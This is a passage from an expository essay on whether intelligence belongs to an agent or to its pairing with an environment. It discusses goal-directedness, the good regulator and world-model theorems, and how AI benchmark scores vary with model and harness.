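Sutton had already connected the two in a 2016 note on McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The definition doesn't cover what it means to have a goal. Sutton proposed that a goal is a property of the relationship between a system and an observer, not really of the system itself. A system has a goal if the observer finds it more useful to understand the system through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. He credited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of understanding a system a *stance*.

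A homeowner predicts a thermostat best by supposing that it wants to keep the room warm. A repairer has to think about its switches and metal strips, so for the repairer it has no goal. Similarly, a weak chess player does best to assume that the computer wants checkmate, while the programmer may beat it by knowing how it works, if the program doesn't look many moves ahead.

This puts an observer into the best-known internalist definition, but the observer isn't the environment. The thermostat would switch on at the same temperature if nobody were watching, and Sutton's view doesn't make the homeowner part of what is intelligent. It does have the odd consequence that a machine can lose its goals when its owner learns how it works.

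The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test, the *unity condition*, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation is likely to cover all of that behaviour and nothing else, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. Explaining the behaviour by its goal therefore shows a pattern that explaining it by its mechanism would not. A simple thermostat fails the test because one mechanism explains everything it does. This is true whether or not the observer has read the manual, so the result depends much less on the observer.

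An internalist might prefer to look for goals directly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* suggests calling a system goal-directed if one can separate its internals into a fairly compact goal and a process that pursues it. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. For instance, one group of researchers trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity, but they had to choose which networks to use as examples of goal-directedness, and they chose ones trained with sparse feedback.

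Among behavioural approaches, Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and others, which scores a system by how well its actions can be predicted by assuming that it is pursuing a stated goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores zero. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so every mouse scores zero, even one that wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that "wanting the cheese" could mean this piece or any piece, now or later. They conclude that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

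### Velocity is relative too

"Only" is too strong, because how well a model fits isn't a matter of opinion. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves at 30. The passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Velocity has no correct value without a frame of reference, but anyone with good instruments will agree on both numbers. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the maze, the goal and the formula will calculate the same score for the mouse.

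*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends its definition of agents in a similar way. The definition depends on several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. The paper denies that this dependence is "an arbitrary observer effect", because it compares systems only under matching choices. For example, someone can compare a robot's agency with a thermostat's by using the same frame of reference for both.

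Physics has a rule for converting velocities between frames. Adding the train's 30 metres per second to a velocity measured on the train gives the velocity measured from the track, and the difference in velocity between two passengers is the same in both frames. Researchers do not yet have a similar rule for relating a thermostat's agency in one frame to its agency in another. They also have no accepted principle for excluding a frame in which a rock is trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. Without such a rule or principle, a claim about agency can be objective, with its frame fully stated, and still be of no use to anyone who has chosen a different frame.

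Even a complete theory of frames would support only the relativity claim. A walking passenger's velocity is a relation between the passenger and the track, but only the passenger is walking.

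## What success implies about the inside of the agent, 2024 to 2026

An internalist can also argue from success instead of definitions. If a system reliably achieves its goals in some environment, perhaps it must contain a description of that environment, which AI researchers call a *world model*. Several theorems have this form, and they are the best formal support for the internalist view because they let us infer something about the inside of an agent from its results.

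### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that controlling a system well requires modelling it. If so, they argued, a brain that keeps its owner alive efficiently must model its surroundings.

In their proof, a regulator sees the state $S$ of some system and produces a response $R$. The state and the response determine the outcome, $Z=\psi(R,S)$. An optimal regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning $Z$ has the lowest possible *entropy*. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, so $R=h(S)$ for some function $h$.

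Suppose that cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and that a thermostat can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. If it heats on only half of the cold days, chosen at random, the room is comfortable 5/6 of the time and cold 1/6 of the time, which is an entropy of 0.65 bits. Heating on every cold day lowers the entropy to zero. The general proof is similar. If a regulator gets different outcomes from the same state, it could lower the entropy by always aiming for whichever of them is more common overall. Choosing at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome doesn't raise the entropy, but it is unnecessarily complicated.

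Here "model" means only the function $h$, which can be trivial. In a cave that stays at 12°C all year, a thermostat that never does anything is an optimal regulator, and $h$ gives the same response to every state. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* argues that it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model. It also points out that a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would count as good because the outcome is predictable. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators aren't models, but considered these needlessly complex.

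Later writers removed some of the theorem's assumptions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, for example, covers regulators that observe the system imperfectly. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects to the definition of a model because it applies even to systems that use no internal model. Thobani thinks that a real model must make predictions that represent things in the world, and that the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

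### Many games and a short note

John Wentworth wrote that Conant and Ashby's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) looked for conditions under which a regulator really would need a model. In his version, the regulator receives information in two stages. It has to store something from the first stage, but as little as possible, and the second stage determines which of many "games" it has to play.

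For example, suppose someone hears a weather forecast in the morning and writes the shortest note that will let them make the right decision in the afternoon. If they only have to decide whether to take an umbrella, and an umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 50%, the note can be one word, and it will be the same for forecasts of 60% and 70%. But if they might be offered a bet on rain at any odds, the note has to record the probability, because a bet worth taking only above 65% is good after a forecast of 70% and bad after a forecast of 60%.

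Wentworth proved that if the games are varied enough, the shortest note that still allows optimal play is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's states, given what the regulator learned in the first stage. This note is a model in a much more ordinary sense than $h$ is. The variety of games makes the model necessary, but the proof doesn't require the note to be stored inside an agent.

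### Agents that cope with change

A *causal* model describes what would happen if someone changed part of the environment. Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent needs such a model to cope with a wide enough range of changes.

Richens and Everitt describe an environment as a set of variables, some of which affect others. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on the environment. Before the agent decides, someone may make a *local intervention*, such as fixing the value of a variable or flipping it from yes to no, or may choose at random between several interventions. The agent knows which change has happened but can't practise in the changed environment. They also assume that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't affect the variables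 that determine the payoff, just as a diagnosis doesn't change the disease.

The agent's *regret* is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the regret is zero after every local intervention and every mixture of them, one can work out the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the agent's payoff from its decisions. This holds in almost all environments, with exceptions only where the numbers happen to balance exactly. If the regret is at most $\delta$, each probability in the recovered model is wrong by at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is zero when $\delta=0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. The recovered graph may also omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

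The method of recovery is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a traveller can wade across a river, which is worth 1 if the river is low and 0 if it is in flood, or take a bridge, which is worth 0.6 either way. An investigator wants to know $p$, the chance that the river floods after heavy rain, and offers the traveller a lottery. With probability $q$ there will be heavy rain, and otherwise engineers will keep the river low. Wading is then worth $1-qp$, so the best traveller switches to the bridge when

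$$1-qp=0.6,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q=\frac{0.4}{p}$$

If the traveller switches at $q=0.5$, then $p$ is 0.8. Similar lotteries might show that the chance of a flood in dry weather is 0.1. Since changing the rain changes the chance of a flood, rain must affect the river. Records of rain and floods alone generally can't establish this. If the traveller's regret can be as high as 0.04, the traveller can switch anywhere between $q=0.45$ and $q=0.55$, so the investigator's estimate of $p$ can be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89.

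Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, to see how the errors depended on regret. They also give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on the patients, the doctor must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The example supports the internalist because the doctor has to bring that knowledge to the ward.

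However, the theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with every local intervention on every variable. Richens and Everitt expected an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. They also expected the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up about such "mediated" decisions.

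### Agents that pursue many goals

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models* (also known as *General agents need world models*), kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

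A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent is a policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. Its *failure rate* is at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

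Let $P$ be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some other state, and let $\hat P$ be the estimate that an investigator can calculate from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues proved that for any $n$ above 1,

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an action that works half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.03 if it can handle depth 501. The limit is also about 0.03 for an agent with a failure rate of 90% that can handle depth 4,501, so even agents that usually fail at long plans need an accurate model.

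To extract the model, the investigator again looks for a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is to push the door ten times and have it open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and its first action, such as turning left or right, commits it to one of these. For $k=6$, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so the best robot picks "more than 6". For $k=7$, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it picks "at most 7". The investigator estimates the door's chance of opening by subtracting a half from the value of $k$ at the switch and dividing by the number of pushes, which gives 0.65. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at $k=70$ and the estimate is 0.695.

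Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. For the most trained agents, the error also fell as the goals got deeper, from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the method still worked.

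These agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, although the extraction method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that an investigator can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent built without one would develop it. Richens and colleagues rely on the theorem for that conclusion. They argue that it rules out the hope, which they trace to Brooks, that an agent could become general without learning a model. Later papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents related theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

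### A model in a list of answers

The robot at the door could work from a list with one entry for each value of $k$, "more than $k$" up to 6 and "at most $k$" from 7. No entry predicts whether the next push will work, but the list still contains a model by Richens and colleagues' definition, because anyone can calculate 0.65 from it. They acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise calls the term "world model" ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The list wouldn't meet Thobani's standard, which requires predictions that the agent can use.

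Shortening the list shows how much of the implied model depends on the range of goals:

| Goals on the list | What the answers reveal about the chance that a push works |
|---|---|
| All values of $k$ from 1 to 9 | It is between 64% and 74% |
| Only $k=3$ and $k=8$ | It is between 36% and 84% |
| Only $k=3$ | It is above 36% |
| Only "open the door now, by pushing or pulling" | It is at least as high as for a pull |
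| Only "stay where you are" | Nothing |

Richens and colleagues also considered short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve in the next step. They proved that even an optimal agent's policy can't be used to narrow down any of the environment's probabilities if the agent is short-sighted. For example, a robot that prefers pushing a door to pulling it might face one that opens 70% of the time when pushed and 40% when pulled, or 7% and 4%, or equally often either way. The theorem therefore implies little about Brooks's can-collecting robot, which had one task and mostly reacted to what was in front of it.

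Failure is also poor evidence about what is inside an agent. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned a good model but plan so badly with it that their method can't recover the model from the agent's choices.

### A thermostat with two beliefs

The narrowest question is whether the agent has a model at all. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having one. They treat the agent and the environment as two coupled systems, as Beer did, but in discrete time steps. The observer chooses which joint states are good, and the agent is a good regulator if the pair can start in a good state and never leave the good states.

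Suppose a heater warms a room by 1° a minute when on, and the room cools by 1° a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19° and off at 21°. The thermostat and room then cycle through four states: on at 19°, on at 20°, off at 21° and off at 20°. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19° or 20°, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20° or 21°. As long as the cycle continues, each belief is true whenever the thermostat holds it, and a sensor reading justifies each change of belief.

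The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, which never changes however complicated the room is. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. At the other extreme, the beliefs an observer would attribute to a detective change as the detective questions witnesses and rules out suspects.

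Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer has to choose the agent's boundary, its goal and how it achieves that goal, and that different choices give the agent different beliefs. They add that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. That seems right, but in the thermostat's case the pattern inside the agent is a single bit, and the rest of what keeps the room comfortable is in the heater and the walls.

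### From many goals to search

A model alone isn't an optimising kernel, because something has to use it. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, an essay that describes itself as speculative, tries to fill this gap with an informal argument. Its example is an AI system trained on 1,000 games with different rules. The system could learn separate tricks for each game and cues for when to use them, but that would take a lot of memory. A more compact solution is a procedure that takes any set of rules and finds winning moves. Such a procedure might also play a 1,001st game without further training, which a collection of separate tricks could not do.

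The essay supports this with a study of a neural network that played CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. Researchers could interpret only one of the network's layers, which detected objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The game varied in how it presented these objects, but its rules never changed, and the researchers couldn't interpret the parts of the network that dealt with the rules. The essay concludes that varied rules would produce general reasoning about rules, and that any sufficiently powerful AI will search internally for ways to achieve a goal. It also relies on the toy formula by Hubinger and colleagues in which variety favours search over habits.

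The argument from memory is plausible but has a gap. In an environment like the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, with 20 states and five actions, there are $20^{10}$ goals of the form "visit these ten states in this order", or about 10 trillion. An agent couldn't store a separate answer for each, but it doesn't need to. A table with only 400 entries can give an action that leads towards the target for each pair of current and target states. An agent that looked up its next target in this table could eventually achieve any of the 10 trillion goals without searching.

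Hubinger and colleagues' formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes each situation needs a completely different policy. When goals share parts, an agent can be very general by reusing a small set of habits. Search has a clearer advantage when the agent must weigh alternatives, as the maintenance robot does when it decides whether to repair the machine or fetch an engineer, or when the rules are new. So an agent that could handle arbitrary environments with limited memory would very probably need something like search. But the world-model theorems don't establish this conclusion, which depends on an estimate of what is easy to store and learn.

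### Where the information is

The theorems do not contradict the claim that intelligence depends on the environment. Richens and colleagues judge an agent against the best that any agent could do in its environment, and they argue that no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in an environment whose workings cannot feasibly be learned.

The relativity claim also still holds, because each theorem starts from a chosen environment and a chosen range of goals or changes. The extracted model describes only that environment, so a robot with perfect knowledge of one building may get lost in the next. The choice of range also affects what an agent has to know. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. An agent that copes with interventions must know this. Ranking the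 two agents would require deciding whether goals or interventions matter more. Neither theorem covers what Kosoy had asked for, an agent that can steer many worlds without being told which one it is in. But the theorems do give the internalist some support, because once the range is fixed and broad enough, all agents that succeed must encode nearly the same information, whether they are brains, planners or lists.

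The bearer claim depends on where that information is. Suppose the robot reads on a notice beside the sticky door that 70% of pushes work, and does the calculation. It will switch at $k=7$ as before, and the investigator will again recover 0.65. If someone changes the number on the notice to 40%, the robot's choices will change although the door hasn't. The theorem attributes the model to the robot's policy in both cases, because the notice is part of what the policy responds to. With this method, the investigator can't tell whether the robot had the number stored or read it from the notice.

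An interactionist can therefore accept both world-model theorems and say that they describe what the agent and its surroundings must together contain. But the theorems also make the bearer claim harder to defend in general. Kirsh had argued against Brooks that an agent must carry whatever relevant information its surroundings don't supply, and the theorems show how much information that can be. Most doors have no notice, and an agent that makes the right choice at one of these from its first action must already have the information. An interactionist who wants to place part of the agent's intelligence outside it has to find something outside that contributes to that choice.

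## Testing the two views on AI models, 2025 and 2026

Philosophers who compare the same person across contexts have to imagine the result, because nobody can raise the same child in both the Stone Age and a city in the clouds. With AI models, researchers can run the comparison. A model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, are a file, and anyone who has the file can run exact copies in many different contexts. The nearest part of a model's context is usually a *harness*, or scaffold, which is software that passes it observations, carries out its actions, and gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model is roughly the optimising kernel, and the harness is part of its context.

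Both views include the dependence claim, so both predict that a better harness will raise scores. They differ on how models will rank. If intelligence is mainly in the model, the better of two models should stay ahead on nearly every *benchmark* (a fixed set of test tasks) and in nearly every reasonable harness, and one number per model should predict most results. If intelligence depends on how a model is paired with a task and harness, rankings should often change when either the task or the harness does. These predictions test the relativity claim but barely test the bearer claim.

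### One number per model

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put models that had taken different tests on a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a continuing version, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as combining 41 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$. Each benchmark also has a slope $\alpha_b$, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

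$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The method estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. If one model has taken two benchmarks, its scores show which is harder and by how much, which makes it possible to compare a model that took only the first with a model that took only the second.

The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort at 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-5's expected score is $1/(1+e^{-0.1\times 10})$, or 73%. The table adds a harder invented benchmark with the same slope, and Claude Fable 5.2, which *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put at 174.

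| Model | Index | Difficulty 140 | Difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | 73% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 97% | 60% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and they would for any difficulty and any positive slope, because the expected score always rises with $C_m$. Only the gaps change. GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 46 points on the easier benchmark and by 10 on the harder one, where neither does well. The formula never predicts that the model with the lower $C_m$ will win. So if two models change places by more than chance would explain, the reversal shows an interaction between model and benchmark that $C_m$ doesn't capture.

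The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* builds a simplified model and reports that the curve fits the benchmarks it examined "pretty well". The fit is worse near 0% and 100%, where real scores vary less than the model assumes.

Psychologists call a single quantity that accounts for the correlations between many tests a *general factor*. Epoch's formula assumes that AI models have one, so the index didn't discover it, though a good fit is evidence for it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) provides some separate support by analysing pooled results from several benchmarks for AI agents. The interaction between model and benchmark was small, and it stayed small whichever combination of benchmark and harness the analysis left out. Models that did well on one benchmark therefore tended to do well on the others.

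This result fits the internalist view, but rapid progress over the several years covered by Epoch's scale could also produce it. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, age alone would predict scores in reading, arithmetic and the long jump, but this would not show that they are one ability. A harder test is to compare models of the same generation, like pupils in the same class.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates a model's capability using only benchmarks in one subject, such as mathematics or software engineering. If a model with a general index of 150 scores 50% on mathematics benchmarks with a difficulty of 160, its mathematics index is 160. The extra 10 points are the interaction between the model and the subject.

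The index's formula also leaves out the harness, so if a developer tests its model in an unusually good one, the gain counts toward the model's score. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, lists better infrastructure for comparing scores on equal terms among the work still to do.

### One set of games, two harnesses

Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the Epoch index, according to Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). If one number were enough to describe a model's ability, the two should do about equally well on everything. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, has tested both models on the newest one.

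The foundation introduced that test, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At each step the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to work out what the cells represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people need, in an attempt to measure efficient learning in Chollet's sense.

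ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The *standard harness*, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes a model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning between actions. The *provider adapter* uses the memory features built by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older parts of a long conversation.

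In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the standard scores from the results the foundation released on 4 December. The adapter scores match those in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's list, is almost certainly an adapter score, because it is far above Fable's standard score and the list's figure for Gemini 4 Argon is also an adapter score. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% means comparing two harnesses as well as two models.

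Fable leads by 11 points in the standard harness and trails by 2 with the adapters, but the 2-point gap may not reflect a real difference. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, depending on its reasoning effort. Scores near the top also give little information about ability. In the example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 95% leaves a model's index uncertain by 4 points, compared with 0.75 for a more informative score.

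The disappearance of the gaps between the models is harder to dismiss. Argon was 31 points behind Fable in the standard harness but is level with it in the other column. A harder set of games might separate the models again, perhaps in the same order as before. But these results rule out using the standard scores to say how far apart the models would be in the software their developers built for them.

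### How much of the variation each explains

Lewontin's method for dividing up a table of scores also works on Astra and Fable. Their four scores average 87.3. Each model's average differs from that by about 2 points, and each harness's average by about 12. The interaction between model and harness shifts each score by about 3 points. Each effect's share of the variation is proportional to its square, so the harness accounts for roughly 90%, the interaction for 7% and the model for 3%.

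Researchers found nearly the opposite on coding tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. One harness offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a model succeeded, differences between models explained 2.7%, and differences between harnesses explained 0.3%.

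Those last two figures are small partly because most of the variation in a list of successes and failures comes from individual tasks and chance. If about half the attempts succeeded, 2.7% of the variance corresponds to model averages that typically lie about 8 points from the mean, and 0.3% to harness averages about 3 points from it. The harness had more effect on how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) a model used. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with the bare command line and 1.3 million in one of the richer harnesses. The harness generally had little effect on success, but Inkling did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in that same richer harness than in the other two.

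Scientific problems fall in between. In *DeltaScience* (2026), tasks account for 52.3% of the variation, and the combination of model and harness for 15.9%. The remaining 31.8% mixes interaction with chance, so it is weaker evidence of "genuine specialization" than the paper suggests. The paper's direct comparisons are more useful. Moving a model called HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Some of that gain came from avoiding timeouts, but a gap of 8.6 points remained among runs that finished in time. Changing the model within a harness changed the score by only 5.1 points in one comparison and 6.0 in the other.

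Lewontin's warning applies here too, because the size of each share depends on how different the study's models and harnesses are. The result therefore doesn't show that harnesses matter twice as much as models. One of the model comparisons was between HY4 and HY4 Flash, a smaller model from the same family. Using a model from 2023 instead would probably have made the models' share much larger, and using a harness that couldn't open files would have done the same for the harnesses' share. The three harnesses in the coding study were all competent, while ARC Prize's standard harness is designed to leave out something the models' developers rely on.

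A large harness effect also doesn't imply that the models' ranking changes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some of the largest effects, including results from HAL, a public leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when it moved from a specialised coding harness to a general-purpose one, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. The paper presents these drops as a reason to distrust comparisons between models. But Sonnet leads by 22 points in both harnesses, so the interaction for this pair is zero. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, and the loss beyond the 34 points that the other two lost is interaction.

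*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's success rate by 27 percentage points, but each test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks. The same harness performed worst with all three models.

Comparing the variance from changing the harness with the variance from changing the model can't reveal the interaction between the two. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI on medical tasks, proves that when every model runs in every harness, the interaction adds the same amount to both variances. In the Astra and Fable table, the average variance is 144 from changing the harness and 15.5 from changing the model. Each includes 10.9 from the interaction, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Finding only that the harness matters more than the model therefore doesn't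 show whether some models suit some harnesses, which is what the two views disagree about.

The studies support a modest version of the relativity claim. Models from different generations keep their order across most tests. When the harness changes, however, models of similar ability can swap places, or a large gap between them can close, so a leaderboard that ranks such models without naming the harness is ranking pairs of model and harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that model-only rankings are less reliable than they appear when an analyst credits the model with everything that the model and harness achieve together.

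### Revealing an ability or adding one

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, has three very different scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, it gets 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turns on retained reasoning and the condensing of old context. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 95.35% with a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan inside it. (Games that scored below 80 got another run at a higher effort setting, and the better score counted.)

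Because the weights were the same each time, an internalist would say that Sol always had the ability and the poorer harnesses hid it, much as a match in an airless packet is still flammable even though it can't light.

The reply is convincing for retained reasoning. ARC Prize says that its standard harness already provides all the information needed to solve each game. The adapter adds no information about the games and only keeps the model from losing its own reasoning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, and we wouldn't judge their intelligence by the result. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on its effort setting, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the adapter. Losing its reasoning therefore seems to have held the model back much more than low effort did. ARC Prize still has a reason to use the standard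 harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it told OpenAI that a shared setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

But unchanged weights aren't enough to show that an ability was already there. A ten-line program could send each chess position to Deep Blue and play the move it returns. The program would win only when connected, though its code would be the same either way, and nobody would say the connection had revealed its talent for chess.

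One way to tell the cases apart is to put a weaker model in the same harness. Here are two invented outcomes:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 10 | 90 |
| Weak model, if the harness does the work | 5 | 85 |
| Weak model, if the harness reveals ability | 5 | 10 |

If the rich harness brings almost any model to top performance, as Deep Blue would for almost any chess player, most of the ability is in the harness. If it does so only for the strong model, that model must be supplying something the weak one lacks. The second outcome has a much larger statistical interaction between model and harness, so the internalist explanation predicts the result that interactionists tend to cite as evidence.

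The actual results give some support to each view. With retained reasoning and condensed context, Sol scored 38.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, though Astra played a separate set of games that ARC Prize keeps partly private. Sol had done worse on that set than on the public one in the official harness, so easier games are unlikely to explain Astra's higher score. The ability to play clearly isn't in those two settings. With Schema, however, Sol came close to Astra's score, so a more elaborate harness closed most of the gap between two generations of model. Running Schema with a much weaker model would show how much of the performance comes from Schema itself.

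A harness adds ability most directly when it contains the answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one official harness for its customer-service benchmark loads worked examples that overlap with the airline test questions. Researchers can catch this by freezing the harness before writing new tasks.

Schema is a less obvious case because it gives the model a method but no answers. People came up with the idea of treating each game as a small physics problem, but the model had to find the laws. In Chollet's terms, the method is prior knowledge, so a fair measure would count it against the model's score. A developer can separately test whether the model needed the method by providing the tools without it. ARC Prize ran a similar test on GPT-6 Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra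 wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. These programs cover much of Schema's method, so "revealing" is the better word for what a harness like Schema does with models as strong as Astra. ARC Prize nonetheless treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested could not run code or take written notes.

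The notes are the best case for the bearer claim. In the standard harness, Astra kept track of one game with lines such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded its position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. Without that line, the same weights could choose a different action. The note is outside the weights and helps determine the next move, so it does for Astra what the notebook does for Otto. An internalist can again widen the agent's boundary to include the notes and the adapter's retained reasoning.

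An experimenter could find out how much the notes contribute by giving them to a weaker model halfway through a game. If the weaker model finished the level as well as Astra would have, the notes must have contained most of the information needed for the remaining moves. If it couldn't use them, the notes would be more like the mechanic's row of parts, which is useful only to someone who knows how to read it.
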